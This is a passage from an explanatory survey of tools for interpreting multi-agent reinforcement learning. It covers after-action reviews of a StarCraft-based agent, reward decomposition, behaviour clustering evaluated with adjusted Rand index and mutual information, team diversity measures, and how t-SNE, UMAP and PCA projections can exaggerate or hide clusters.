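### A lost battle, decision by decision

Totals over 50 matches don't show why an agent lost a particular match. To examine individual losses, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues (2021), in *Why did my AI Agent Lose?*, adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army developed in the 1970s in which a reviewer writes down what should have happened, what did happen and why. The researchers' game, Tug-of-War, uses the engine of the video game StarCraft 2. Two AI players buy troops every 30 seconds, for up to 40 rounds, and the troops fight along two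 lanes. A player wins by destroying one of the opponent's two bases.

The agent under review plans two steps ahead. It uses neural networks to pick out promising purchases, predict what the game will look like after each one, and estimate the chance of winning from there. The tool first shows a timeline of the whole game so the reviewer can choose which decisions to examine. It then replays the game around a decision and displays the agent's predictions as a tree. At each level, the reviewer answers written questions before going further.

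Tabatabai and colleagues illustrate this with an invented user called Jane, who finds faults that they had already found in their own trained agent. At decision 11, the opponent bought nine Marines for the bottom lane, but the agent had predicted a single unit of another type. At decision 12, the agent rated most of its options as 98 to 99 per cent likely to win, and bought troops for the top lane. Its base in the bottom lane began to lose health at decision 13, and the agent lost the game as a result.

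Jane concludes that the agent underestimated the threat. The agent's confident predictions support this, but they don't show that a purchase for the bottom lane would have saved the game. To find out, someone would have to restart the game from decision 12 with that purchase and play it to the end, preferably many times.

At decision 13, two of the agent's options differ by only one Marine, the weakest unit in the game, but the agent gives one a 98.7 per cent chance of winning and the other 0.5 per cent. This looks like an error in the network that predicts the next state, although a single unit could conceivably decide a close game. A prediction that a base's health will rise is definitely an error, because bases in this game can never regain health. One example is enough to prove that such a fault exists, but not to show how common it is.

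### Dividing up the reward

Penn State's *Middleware for Interactive XAI with Tree-based AI Performance Evaluation* describes a project to make after-action reviews and decision trees available for a wider range of agents and wargames. The project, which the US Army sponsored for two years from February 2024, is part of the work behind MIXTAPE. Kitware has released MIXTAPE's core components as open-source software.

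One feature of MIXTAPE is reward decomposition. The reward at each step is usually one number, even if the designers want the agents to do several things. In *CybORGView*, an interface for watching agents defend a simulated computer network, the training signal is also a single number for each action. Often this number is a weighted sum:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Each rᵢ is the reward for one objective, and wᵢ is its weight. MIXTAPE records the parts of the reward separately and plots them over the episode. Suppose two teams each score 10 points on a mission that rewards reaching a hill and destroying enemy units. One team earns 9 points for reaching the hill and 1 for destroying units, while the other earns 2 and 8. The plots would show that the teams played very differently despite their equal totals.

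Kitware presents these charts as showing when agents put one objective ahead of another. What they record, though, is the rewards that agents received, which may differ from what drove their choices. A team might earn most of its points by fighting only because the enemy stood in its way. To tell the difference, an analyst would need the agent's estimates of each part of the return for the actions it could have taken:

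| Action | Expected from reaching the hill | Expected from fighting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Go around | 6 | 0 | 6 |

In this invented case, the agent attacks because of the points for fighting. If it counted only the points for the hill, it would go around. An agent that learns a single estimate of the total return can't provide such a table.

MIXTAPE also represents policies as deterministic finite automata, which are state machines with a finite number of states and exactly one next state for each state and event. For example, a scout's machine might have it advance until it sees an enemy, fight until its health is low, and then retreat. If the diagram has no arrow leading out of "retreat", a reader can see that the scout never returns to the battle. Kitware reports that these diagrams were particularly useful for understanding failures.

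A neural network may fight one visible enemy and flee from another because of differences in distance or terrain. A machine with only one event for "enemy in sight" is too simple to represent both responses. Without more states and events, it will sometimes be wrong. An analyst should therefore measure how often the machine and the network agree, as Kravaris and colleagues did for their trees. Kitware doesn't report this figure or any measured results for its other methods.

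One of those methods groups agents by the activity inside their neural networks to find coordination between teammates. Similar activity could mean that two agents are coordinating, or that they are looking at the same thing. An analyst could check this by showing the same observations to agents that had never played together. MIXTAPE's StarCraft environments vary the starting positions, number of units and victory conditions, and can build terrain from real elevation data, so researchers could use them to see whether a pattern found in one battle appears in others.

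### Measures chosen by hand and learned from data

The 13 Pommerman behaviours have clear definitions, so another researcher could count them in a different team or after a change to the reward function. But the counts miss any behaviour that the students didn't think to define. If the agents had learned to trap an opponent in a corridor by standing at both ends, the scripts might have counted this as idling.

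A learned measure can pick up patterns that nobody anticipated. Lee and colleagues used an autoencoder to group their snakes, and Wai and Geng trained a neural network to summarise sequences of actions as team strategies in StarCraft battles. But learned groups are unlabelled, so someone has to work out what the members of each group have in common. In some of the earlier work that Saulières reviews, researchers also recorded handmade features, such as the agent's position, to identify and analyse the clusters. Those features limit what the researchers can recognise, even though they didn't determine the clusters.

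Both kinds of measure can miss teamwork if they describe agents one at a time. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) raises this problem about diagrams that show each agent's most likely sequence of tasks side by side. Suppose two robots can each start with the left or the right apple, and an analyst records how often each combination occurs:

| | Robot B starts left | Robot B starts right |
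|---|---|---|
| Robot A starts left | 20% | 40% |
| Robot A starts right | 40% | 0% |

The two robots split up in 80 per cent of episodes and both go left in the other 20 per cent. Each robot starts with the left apple in 60 per cent of episodes, so a separate diagram for each robot would wrongly suggest that they usually go left together. The paper's method uses a single diagram to show which tasks the team must finish before it can start others, and a table to show which agent does each task.

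Case studies can also lead to new handmade measures. None of the rankings in MARLens had shown how long a junction kept the same direction green. Once the specialist saw the problem in episode 17, this was an obvious thing to measure, and a short script could calculate it for every episode.

### From one case to a rate

The specialist found episode 17 by sorting about 50 episodes by speed loss and looking at the lowest. Jane started with a game that the agent had lost. Looking at extremes is a sensible way to find faults, but it doesn't show how common they are, since some episode will always have the lowest speed loss. Training the lights once also can't show whether the one-sided strategy is a regular stage of learning or a chance result of one seed.

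To estimate a rate, researchers could call an episode one-sided if any junction keeps the same direction green for at least 90 per cent of the time. They could then train the lights with 20 new seeds and count the runs that include such an episode. If none did, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because 20 runs at that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing no cases. Repeating the count with a different switching penalty would show whether the penalty makes the strategy more common. The penalty is a plausible cause because a junction that never switches never incurs it.

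It is also hard to tell how much the tools contributed. The six experts who evaluated MARLens had advised Zhang and colleagues on what it should do, and three of them carried out the case studies. The specialist said MARLens was quicker than writing his own programs to find such problems, as he would previously have had to do. Zhang and colleagues knew of no comparable system to test it against, but a spreadsheet of each episode's speed loss and reward, together with the simulator's ordinary replay, would have been a fair comparison. The spreadsheet would have shown the mismatch in episode 17, and the replay would have shown the jam.

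## Behaviour clusters checked against known labels

A case study can show that a tool helped someone find a behaviour, but not how many behaviours the tool missed, because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers can test a clustering method more strictly on recordings whose origin they already know. They hide the labels, let the method group the recordings, then compare the groups with the labels.

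### Clusters named after the fact

An early study of agents in a team game had no such labels. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, in which each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. They cut recorded games into two-second clips of 30 steps and described each step by 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent could see its teammate. A variational autoencoder compressed the 1,680 values in each clip to 128 numbers. A Gaussian mixture model, which represents data as a combination of overlapping bell-shaped distributions, then sorted the clips into 32 clusters.

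The researchers could recognise many of the clusters as tactics, such as waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared, while defending the home base became more common towards the end. The researchers used the frequencies of the 32 clusters as a "fingerprint" for each type of player. Human players' fingerprints were closest to those of agents that had trained for 200,000 games, less than half of the 450,000 games in the full training run.

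These trends are informative because the clusters stayed the same while the agents changed. But the researchers chose the number of clusters, 32, and some clusters were easy to obtain. For example, one of the 56 features recorded whether the agent was in its home base, so a cluster of clips set there is unsurprising. Jaderberg and colleagues also don't report how many clips in the "teammate following" cluster show an agent following its teammate. People could have measured this by labelling a random sample of clips without knowing which clusters they belonged to.

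### One code for the team and one for each agent

*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) presents MOHBA (Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer), which learns from trajectories alone, without rewards or access to the agents' networks. For each trajectory, it produces a code z for the team and a code zⁱ for each agent i, each a list of four or eight numbers. An analyst can therefore see that two teams differ and which members account for the difference.

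Training maximises this objective:

J = E[Σ log π(aₜⁱ | sₜ, zⁱ)] − β { E[Σ KL(q(zⁱ | τ) ‖ p(zⁱ | z))] + E[KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z))] }

E is an average over the recorded trajectories τ and the codes drawn for them. The logarithm term is high when the model gives a high probability to the actions the agents took. The model predicts agent i's action aₜⁱ from only the state sₜ and that agent's code. If agents start from the same place but head for different hills, the model can't tell from the state which hill an agent will choose, so the code has to contain that information.

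KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The sum of KL terms compares two estimates of each agent's code, q from the whole trajectory and p from the team's code alone. This penalty links the agents' codes to the team's code, because it is small when the team's code is enough to predict what each member does. The last KL term keeps the team codes close to p(z), a mixture of eight bell-shaped distributions. The weight β sets the strength of the penalties, and the researchers tried 0.0001 and 0.01.

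They chose a mixture for p(z) because it produces clearly separated clusters. Gaps on the map are therefore partly due to this choice, and don't by themselves show that the agents' behaviour falls into separate kinds.

### Three hills and two circles

In the simplest test, three agents start at the same point and earn rewards by climbing any of three equally distant hills. Omidshafiei and colleagues trained them 50 times with different seeds and saved a trajectory every 200 steps, 25,000 in all. Two of the runs ended with similar returns although the agents had settled on different hills. On MOHBA's map, the team codes of these two runs were separated, but agent 1's codes were close together. The recorded paths confirmed that agent 1 had behaved the same way in both runs.

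Each agent's own codes formed three prominent clusters, consistent with the three hills it could prefer. Among the team codes, one cluster held trajectories from early in training, before the agents had settled on a hill. In another, all three agents went to the top-left hill. Three agents and three hills allow 27 combinations, but the paper doesn't report how many occurred or how many had their own cluster. This would have been easy to test, because a short script can label every trajectory with the hills where the agents finished.

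The coordination game gives a clearer answer. Two agents move around a field with two circles, A and B, and both receive the same reward at every step:

| | Agent 1 in A | Agent 1 in B | Agent 1 outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 0 in A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 0 in B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 0 outside | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over 50 training runs and 20,000 trajectories, each agent learned two behaviours, going to A and going to B. The team codes formed three dominant clusters, which matched the three rewarded combinations of the four possible. MOHBA had no access to the rewards, so it must have learned from the agents' behaviour that the fourth combination was missing.

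One training run kept switching between two of the team clusters. The agents' codes showed that agent 0 behaved consistently while agent 1 changed its preference. The reward table implies that agent 0 was staying in A, because agent 1 could then go to either circle for the same reward.

The separate codes for agents were useful here but not needed to find the three clusters. In the paper's appendix, a "flat" autoencoder with a single code for the whole team found the same three. An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward, did not find the same clusters.

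### Four stages of hide-and-seek

The only test against external labels used OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, where two hiders and two seekers can move boxes and a ramp. OpenAI had published policies from several stages of training, with human descriptions of the agents' behaviour at each stage. Omidshafiei and colleagues used policies from four stages: running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. They recorded 100 trajectories from each, shuffled all 400, and trained MOHBA without the labels. They then coloured the points by label and saw clusters that "correspond well" to the human descriptions, both for the team and for individual agents.

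The seekers from the running-and-chasing stage stood out most. Fort building and ramp defence lay slightly closer together than ramp use and ramp defence, although ramp use came between them in training. The researchers suggest that this is because the seekers struggle to reach the hiders during both fort building and ramp defence. This is a plausible explanation of the distances on the map, but they didn't test it.

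The labels describe policies, not single episodes. Because the agents and objects started in random places, an episode labelled "ramp use" may contain no ramp use. All 100 trajectories with one label also came from the same saved policies. Those policies may share a habit unrelated to the named strategy, such as turning sharply, and MOHBA could have separated the trajectories by that habit. Researchers could test for this by training agents to the same stages with several new seeds. If the clusters reflect strategy, fort builders from different seeds should fall in the same cluster.

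The four stages were also an easy test, because people had identified them as distinctive. Policies saved between two stages would be harder to classify.

### A score for agreement

With coloured plots, readers have to judge by eye how well clusters and labels agree. To calculate a score, an analyst first assigns every trajectory to a cluster, for example with K-means, which divides points into K groups around K centres. The Rand index is the share of all pairs of trajectories that have either the same cluster and the same label or different clusters and different labels. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (2026) points out that this index is close to 1 for almost any reasonable clustering, because most pairs have different clusters and different labels anyway.

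The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. In the form that *Riemannian Optimization on Relaxed Indicator Matrix Manifold* (2025) gives, it amounts to:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that share both a label and a cluster. M is the average of two counts, the number of pairs that share a label and the number that share a cluster. E is the value of S expected by chance, which is the product of those two counts divided by the total number of pairs. The index is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random clustering.

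Suppose an analyst has four episodes from each hide-and-seek stage, and the method can't tell fort building from ramp defence:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp use | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fort building | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ramp defence | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The 16 episodes form 120 pairs, of which 24 share a label, 24 share a cluster and 16 share both. By chance, 24 × 24 / 120 = 4.8 pairs would share both on average, so the adjusted Rand index is (16 − 4.8) / (24 − 4.8), or 0.58. The plain Rand index is 0.87, but a random division into four equal clusters would average 0.68.

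Normalised mutual information, the measure that Hu and colleagues use, gives 0.75 for this table. It can be misleading when there are many clusters. Putting every episode in its own cluster would be useless, yet it would give a normalised mutual information of 0.67 and an adjusted Rand index of 0. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (2025) lists as a known problem that normalised mutual information tends to vary with the number of clusters. The adjusted Rand index can misrepresent similarity when clusters differ widely in size, according to *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024). The table shows which two strategies the method confused, which neither score does.

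### Reading the baseline table

Omidshafiei and colleagues do report numbers for other properties. They compared MOHBA with the LSTM and the flat autoencoder on two measures where lower is better: each model's error in predicting the agents' actions, and the distance of trajectories from the average trajectory of their cluster.

| | Hill climbing: action error | Hill climbing: distance within clusters | Coordination: action error | Coordination: distance within clusters |
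|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.8 ± 0.1 | 0.47 ± 0.19 | 2.9 ± 0.1 | 0.34 ± 0.15 |
| Flat autoencoder | 6.9 ± 0.4 | 0.18 ± 0.13 | 5.0 ± 0.3 | 0.16 ± 0.10 |
| MOHBA | 1.3 ± 0.1 | 0.17 ± 0.13 | 2.4 ± 0.3 | 0.16 ± 0.10 |

MOHBA predicts actions far better than the flat model, with an error of 1.3 compared with 6.9 in hill climbing. Part of this advantage may come from MOHBA's longer code. The flat model encodes the whole team's behaviour in at most eight numbers, whereas MOHBA uses up to eight for each agent, or 24 for three agents. The researchers found that longer codes reduced MOHBA's error. Giving the flat model a 24-number code would show how much of the advantage comes from MOHBA's two-level structure.

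The 16 clusters are hardly any tighter than the flat model's. In hill climbing, the distance within clusters is 0.17 against the flat model's 0.18, a small difference given the variation of 0.13, and in the coordination game there is no difference. With four clusters, the flat model's were slightly tighter in hill climbing, at 0.44 against 0.46. Adding clusters reduces this distance in any case, and it reaches zero when every trajectory has its own cluster.

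Good predictions don't guarantee that the clusters match the policies. Hu and colleagues tested this on eight single-agent tasks where they knew which policy had produced each trajectory. An ordinary variational autoencoder followed by K-means scored between 0.00 and 0.10 in normalised mutual information on every task. Their own autoencoder had the same encoder and decoder design but pulled the codes towards a set of cluster centres during training. It scored at least 0.87 on six of the tasks. On the other two, its training loss had no significant correlation with its agreement with the true labels. MOHBA's mixture of clouds may help it in a similar way, but its low action error is not evidence that it does.

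A high score should also be compared with the score from a simple rule. In one of these tasks, a simulated cheetah ran under either a mediocre policy or an expert one. Grouping the trajectories by total reward alone scored 0.97, almost as high as the new method's 0.99. With a four-legged "ant", the same rule scored only 0.05. For hide-and-seek, a suitable rule might group episodes by how far the agents moved the ramp and the boxes.

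### The 54 and 61 per cent accuracies

Omidshafiei and colleagues also tested how much information the team codes contain about hill climbing. They divided trajectories into five classes by how far apart the agents finished, and trained a small network to predict the class from the code's similarity to a set of cluster centres. Its accuracy was 54.27 per cent on trajectories held back from training. For five classes of total return, accuracy was 60.98 per cent.

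If each class holds a fifth of the trajectories, random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, so both results are well above chance. However, the paper describes the bins only as "equal-sized", which could also mean that each covered an equal range of values. Some classes might then be much larger than others, and always guessing the largest would be right more than 20 per cent of the time. About 76 per cent of the trajectories earned at least half of the highest return. If five equal ranges started at zero, the top three classes would contain all of these trajectories, so the largest class would hold at least a quarter of the data.

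The researchers held back 20 per cent of the trajectories for testing but don't say whether they kept whole training runs together. Trajectories saved 200 steps apart in one run can be almost identical. If trajectories from the same run were split between training and testing, the network could have scored well by recognising near-copies.

### More than one right answer

A low score doesn't always mean that a clustering is wrong. In another experiment by Hu and colleagues, an agent had to collect one of four numbered balls, which changed places at random among four fixed positions. Each of the four policies had its own number and always went for that ball. The clustering method almost always grouped the trajectories by the ball's position instead. Four policies that each go to a fixed position would produce the same collection of trajectories, so the data fit both explanations equally well.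 Yet a score against the numbers would be close to zero, because a ball's position is unrelated to its number. The method recovered the numbers only when it started from a grouping that already agreed with them fairly well.

Labels can also describe different properties of an agent. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) separates what an individual prefers from how consistently it acts on that preference, and models consistency with a "temperature". Suppose an agent values one action at 0.8 and another at 0.2. It takes the better action 99.8 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but only 65 per cent at a temperature of 1. A method that ignores this difference may put two agents with the same goal in separate clusters. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues classified trajectories more accurately when they modelled both properties than when they assumed one temperature for all individuals.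 The distinction matters for recordings made during training, which include exploratory actions.

Even without labels, researchers can check whether a clustering is stable. *Urban Deceleration Behavior Modes Under Scene Context* (2026) did this for how drivers slow down in city traffic. K-means with four clusters gave an average adjusted Rand index of 0.90 across 50 resamples of the data. But a method that looks for dense groups separated by sparse regions found no clusters in the same data. The braking seems to vary continuously, and K-means divides it at nearly the same places each time. Repeatedly dividing adults into four groups by height could also give similar boundaries, even though there aren't four kinds of adult.

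### Differences within a team

Sometimes an analyst wants to know how much teammates differ, without sorting them into clusters. *System Neural Diversity* (2023) introduced a measure for this. It takes recorded observations, gives each one to the policies of two agents, and measures the distance between the actions they would choose. In the version that *Graph-SND* (2026) sets out, d(i, j) is the average Wasserstein distance between the two agents' action distributions. For two bell curves of the same width, this is simply the distance between their centres. The diversity of a team of n agents is the average over all pairs:

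SND = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ d(i, j)

Both policies receive the same observation, so a difference between them can't come from the agents having been in different places, as it can with recorded trajectories. But the analyst needs access to the policies, and the agents must share the same kinds of observations and actions.

Reducing a team to one number loses a lot of information, as *System Neural Diversity* warns. Suppose two of three agents are identical and the third is at a distance of 2 from both. The average distance is (0 + 2 + 2) / 3, or 1.33. A team whose three members are all 1.33 apart has the same average, even though no two of them are identical. The table of pairwise distances would distinguish the two teams.

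The measure can also miss a division of labour. Two robots might share one policy in which the robot nearer the base guards it and the other collects apples. Given the same observation, they would act identically, so the measure gives them zero diversity even though they always do different jobs. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises existing approaches for tying behaviours to particular agents, and proposes a measure that doesn't depend on which agent carries out which behaviour.

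*JaxAHT* (2026) presents a software library for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates. Its developers trained a classifier to recognise pairs of agents from their observations and actions, then plotted the classifier's internal codes with t-SNE, a projection method. The pairs occupied largely separate regions, which the developers take as confirmation that their behaviour is diverse. This is a weaker test than MOHBA's because the classifier was trained to tell the pairs apart, using their identities as labels. The result shows that the pairs are distinguishable, but a small difference in behaviour could be enough to make them so.

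*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) groups teammates' strategies in the cooking game Overcooked without using labels. It trains an agent to respond to each group, and the agent works out during play which group a new partner resembles. This suggests that a practical way to test a clustering is to check whether an agent cooperates better when it knows its partner's cluster.

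Some researchers now control diversity as well as measuring it. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scales the part of each policy that is unique to the agent until the team reaches a target diversity, and adjusts the target according to the rewards. A high diversity score for a team trained this way doesn't show that the game alone led its members to specialise.

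Theory can also supply a known answer to test against. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) prove that whether differences between agents can increase the reward depends on how the reward function combines their efforts. Suppose two agents each divide one unit of effort between two tasks. If each task's score is the larger of the two contributions, a pair of specialists earns 1 + 1 = 2, while two agents that divide their effort identically earn 1. If each score is the sum of the contributions, both pairs earn 2. An analyst could train teams under the two reward functions with many seeds and check whether a clustering method finds more specialised teams under the first. If it didn't, the analyst would have to look at the agents' efforts directly, because the teams might have failed to learn to specialise.

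## Errors introduced by drawing behaviour in two dimensions

A feature vector may hold eight numbers or 128, and software has to reduce it to a point in two dimensions before an analyst can brush a behaviour cluster on a scatter plot. This projection can exaggerate or hide clusters, even when the vectors describe the agents well. MARLViz's scatter plot and MARLens's t-SNE views both depend on this projection.

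### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest common method. It finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation. Each agent's positions along these two directions become its coordinates.

A two-dimensional PCA plot shows only the two directions in which the agents vary most, so agents that differ only in other directions appear at the same point. The plot never shows two agents further apart than they are, because leaving out coordinates cannot increase a distance. For example, two agents that differ by 3, 4 and 12 along three directions are 13 apart, but a plot of the first two directions shows them 5 apart. Agents that appear far apart therefore do differ, but agents that appear close together may differ just as much. PCA software also reports how much of the total variance the two directions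 capture. If the figure is 60 per cent, the plot leaves out the other 40 per cent.

### How t-SNE places the points

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced a method that keeps neighbours together instead of preserving distances. For an agent i with feature vector xᵢ, t-SNE gives every other agent j a neighbour probability:

p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / 2σᵢ²)

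The sum runs over all agents k except i, so the probabilities for each agent add up to 1. If σᵢ is 1 and an agent has three others at distances 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities are 81, 18 and 1.5 per cent. The nearest agent therefore gets most of the probability.

The analyst chooses the perplexity, which is roughly how many neighbours each agent should have, and the software adjusts each agent's width σᵢ until the probabilities match it. Agents in crowded regions therefore get a smaller σᵢ than isolated agents. The software then averages the two directions, using pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n for n agents, so that all the pᵢⱼ add up to 1.

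On the plane, where agent i has position yᵢ, a different formula gives the probabilities:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹

This sum runs over all pairs of different agents. The function falls more slowly with distance than the exponential does, which lets moderately distant agents spread out instead of crowding into the middle. The software moves the points step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

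KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The projection algorithm stops at an arrangement of points that no small movement improves. There may be many such arrangements, so a different starting position can produce a different plot.

The divergence penalises separating neighbours much more than placing distant points together. If a pair of close neighbours has p = 0.1 and the plot separates them so that q = 0.01, the pair adds 0.23 to the sum. If a more distant pair has p = 0.01 and the plot puts them together so that q = 0.1, it adds −0.02. The second error is penalised only indirectly, because all the q values must add up to 1 and a higher q for one pair leaves less for the others. t-SNE is therefore better at keeping neighbours together than at keeping distant points apart.

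### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced the other popular method in *UMAP* (2018). UMAP links each agent to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, with weaker links for more distant ones. It then arranges the points to minimise a cross-entropy, which in its basic form amounts to:

Σ [v log(v/w) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − w))]

For each pair, v is the strength of the link in the original data and w is its strength on the plane. The second term penalises drawing two unlinked agents close together. Computing it for every pair would be slow, so UMAP uses a random sample of unlinked pairs at each step, a shortcut called negative sampling. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) discusses this shortcut and the forces it creates between points. *Reviewer #2* (2025) finds that the two methods differ mainly in how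 they draw the plot rather than in how they model the original relationships.

### Sizes, gaps and total spread

Since t-SNE adjusts the Gaussian width σᵢ for each agent, it can draw a tight cluster and a loose one at the same size. Suppose ten snakes play almost identically, and another ten, far from the first group, differ from each other in the same pattern but by fifty times as much. The widths in the second group will also be fifty times as large, so t-SNE will compute the same probabilities within both groups. A reader could wrongly conclude from the plot that the two groups vary equally.

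The gap between clusters depends on the perplexity as well as the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, solve a simple case exactly. Imagine 100 agents that play in only two ways, 50 in each, with a distance of 1 between the two kinds. In the best possible plot, each kind collapses to a single point, and the distance between the two points is √(exp(1/2σ²) − 1), where σ follows from the perplexity:

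| Perplexity | Distance in the data | Distance on the plot |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 90 | 1 | 1.2 |

Both plots reproduce the neighbour probabilities perfectly, so neither is more correct. Each agent is identical to 49 others, and the gap grows without limit as the perplexity falls towards 49.

A t-SNE plot also can't show whether a group of agents behaves in widely different ways or differs only in tiny details, because the plot's total spread doesn't reflect the scale of the distances in the data. If every distance becomes ten times as large, every σᵢ does too, and the probabilities stay the same. Bergam and colleagues prove that multiplying all distances by any positive number leaves the possible plots unchanged.

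### Same plot, different clusters

The main theorem in the same paper concerns how strongly data are clustered. It uses the silhouette score, which compares an agent's average distance a from its own cluster with its average distance b from the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average score over all agents is close to 1 when clusters are tight and well separated, and close to 0 when they are barely separated. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset with at least two clusters, each with more than one point, and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset whose average score is ε times the original. At every perplexity, t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots for the impostor as for the original.

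The proof rests on a property of the neighbour probabilities. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies each exponential by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. In the following invented example, all agents in a group are equally far apart, and so are all pairs from different groups:

| | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score |
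|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 100 added to every squared distance | 10.05 | 10.77 | 0.07 |

The t-SNE plots of the original and altered data are the same, even though the distances differ greatly. Agents in different groups are four times as far apart as agents in the same group in the original data, but only 7 per cent further apart in the altered data.

Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with measurements of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. Their impostor dataset had far weaker clusters, but its plot was nearly indistinguishable from that of the original data. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both datasets but placed them in different positions, so its invariance is only approximate.

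The theorem's impostor needs one fewer dimension than there are points, which for 216 snakes means 215 numbers per snake. This construction therefore can't produce an impostor if an autoencoder has already reduced each snake to eight numbers. It is more relevant to raw records, such as 400 recorded steps per snake. Applying PCA first, a common precaution, breaks the exact invariance, but Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots and very different cluster strengths.

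Whether this counts as an error depends on what the extra distance represents. If a record includes hundreds of irrelevant, randomly varying features, they add roughly the same amount to every squared distance. By ignoring that amount, t-SNE can reveal clusters that the noise would otherwise hide, a benefit Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. But if all the features describe real differences in play, the plot makes agents in different clusters look much less alike than they are.

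A companion theorem shows that tiny changes in the data can produce completely different plots. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce from the same number of points, there are two datasets, one for each plot, whose corresponding squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small amount. In a demonstration with 200 points that were all equally far apart, changing the squared distances by at most 1 per cent produced very different plots. UMAP was also unstable on these data. Points in high-dimensional data are often almost equally far apart, because distances between random points become more equal as the number of dimensions grows.

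These theorems establish that misleading datasets exist, not how often they occur in practice.

### Hidden outliers and a single point in the middle

An analyst may also search a plot for one agent that plays unlike all the others. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty gap between it and the rest of the data by the diameter of the rest (or by 1 if the diameter is smaller). They prove that when there are many points, no finished t-SNE plot can show a value above about 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the data. An outlier's neighbour probabilities still add up to 1, so it always has neighbours that attract it. If a plot placed it too far away, moving it closer would reduce the divergence, so the plot would not be finished.

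A gap of three diameters would still be obvious, so this limit alone wouldn't hide an outlier. The experimental results are more worrying, because t-SNE seldom showed a value above 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records separate, while t-SNE mixed them with the ordinary ones. UMAP tended to place outliers even deeper inside clusters.

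Adding a single point at the average of a dataset can make t-SNE hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the average, the clusters disappeared from the plot. In so many dimensions, the average is closer to almost every point than the points are to each other, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly all of them. For a perplexity of 1, they prove that adding such a point can make a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 indistinguishable from one with no clusters. An analyst could cause this by accident by adding an "average agent" to a plot of raw records for reference. One such point affected UMAP much less.

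In a t-SNE plot of 2,225 BBC news articles about five topics, adding 220 points between the groups roughly halved the silhouette score. But adding 1,100 distant outliers left the topics as clear as before, and the outliers no longer looked distant in the plot.

### Why analysts keep misreading the plots

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics systems. They sorted the uses of projections into seven tasks and compared each with earlier tests of the methods:

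| Better suited to t-SNE and UMAP | Better suited to PCA and similar methods |
|---|---|
| Finding an agent's neighbours | Comparing distances between points |
| Finding clusters | Comparing distances between clusters |
| Finding outliers | Comparing how dense clusters are |
| | Judging how far apart labelled classes are |

t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. Researchers mostly chose suitable methods for the tasks in the left column, but often used t-SNE and UMAP for those on the right as well. About 44 per cent of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. The problem isn't confined to t-SNE and UMAP, since around half the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling, another method that aims to preserve distances, were also unsuitable in whole or in part.

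The review counts mismatches between methods and tasks, which do not necessarily lead to false conclusions. For example, researchers could use t-SNE to compare clusters and then confirm the result with the original data. Jeon and colleagues had to judge each use mainly by the method's name, because nearly all the papers left out settings such as perplexity.

Jeon and colleagues' table conflicts with the fraud experiment on outliers. They rely partly on a user study in which people found outliers more accurately with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA. The difference may come from the kind of outlier. A point that lies between two clusters can remain visibly separate on a t-SNE plot, while a very distant one may end up at a cluster's edge. Relying on t-SNE to find an unusual policy would be unwise until someone tests this for agents.

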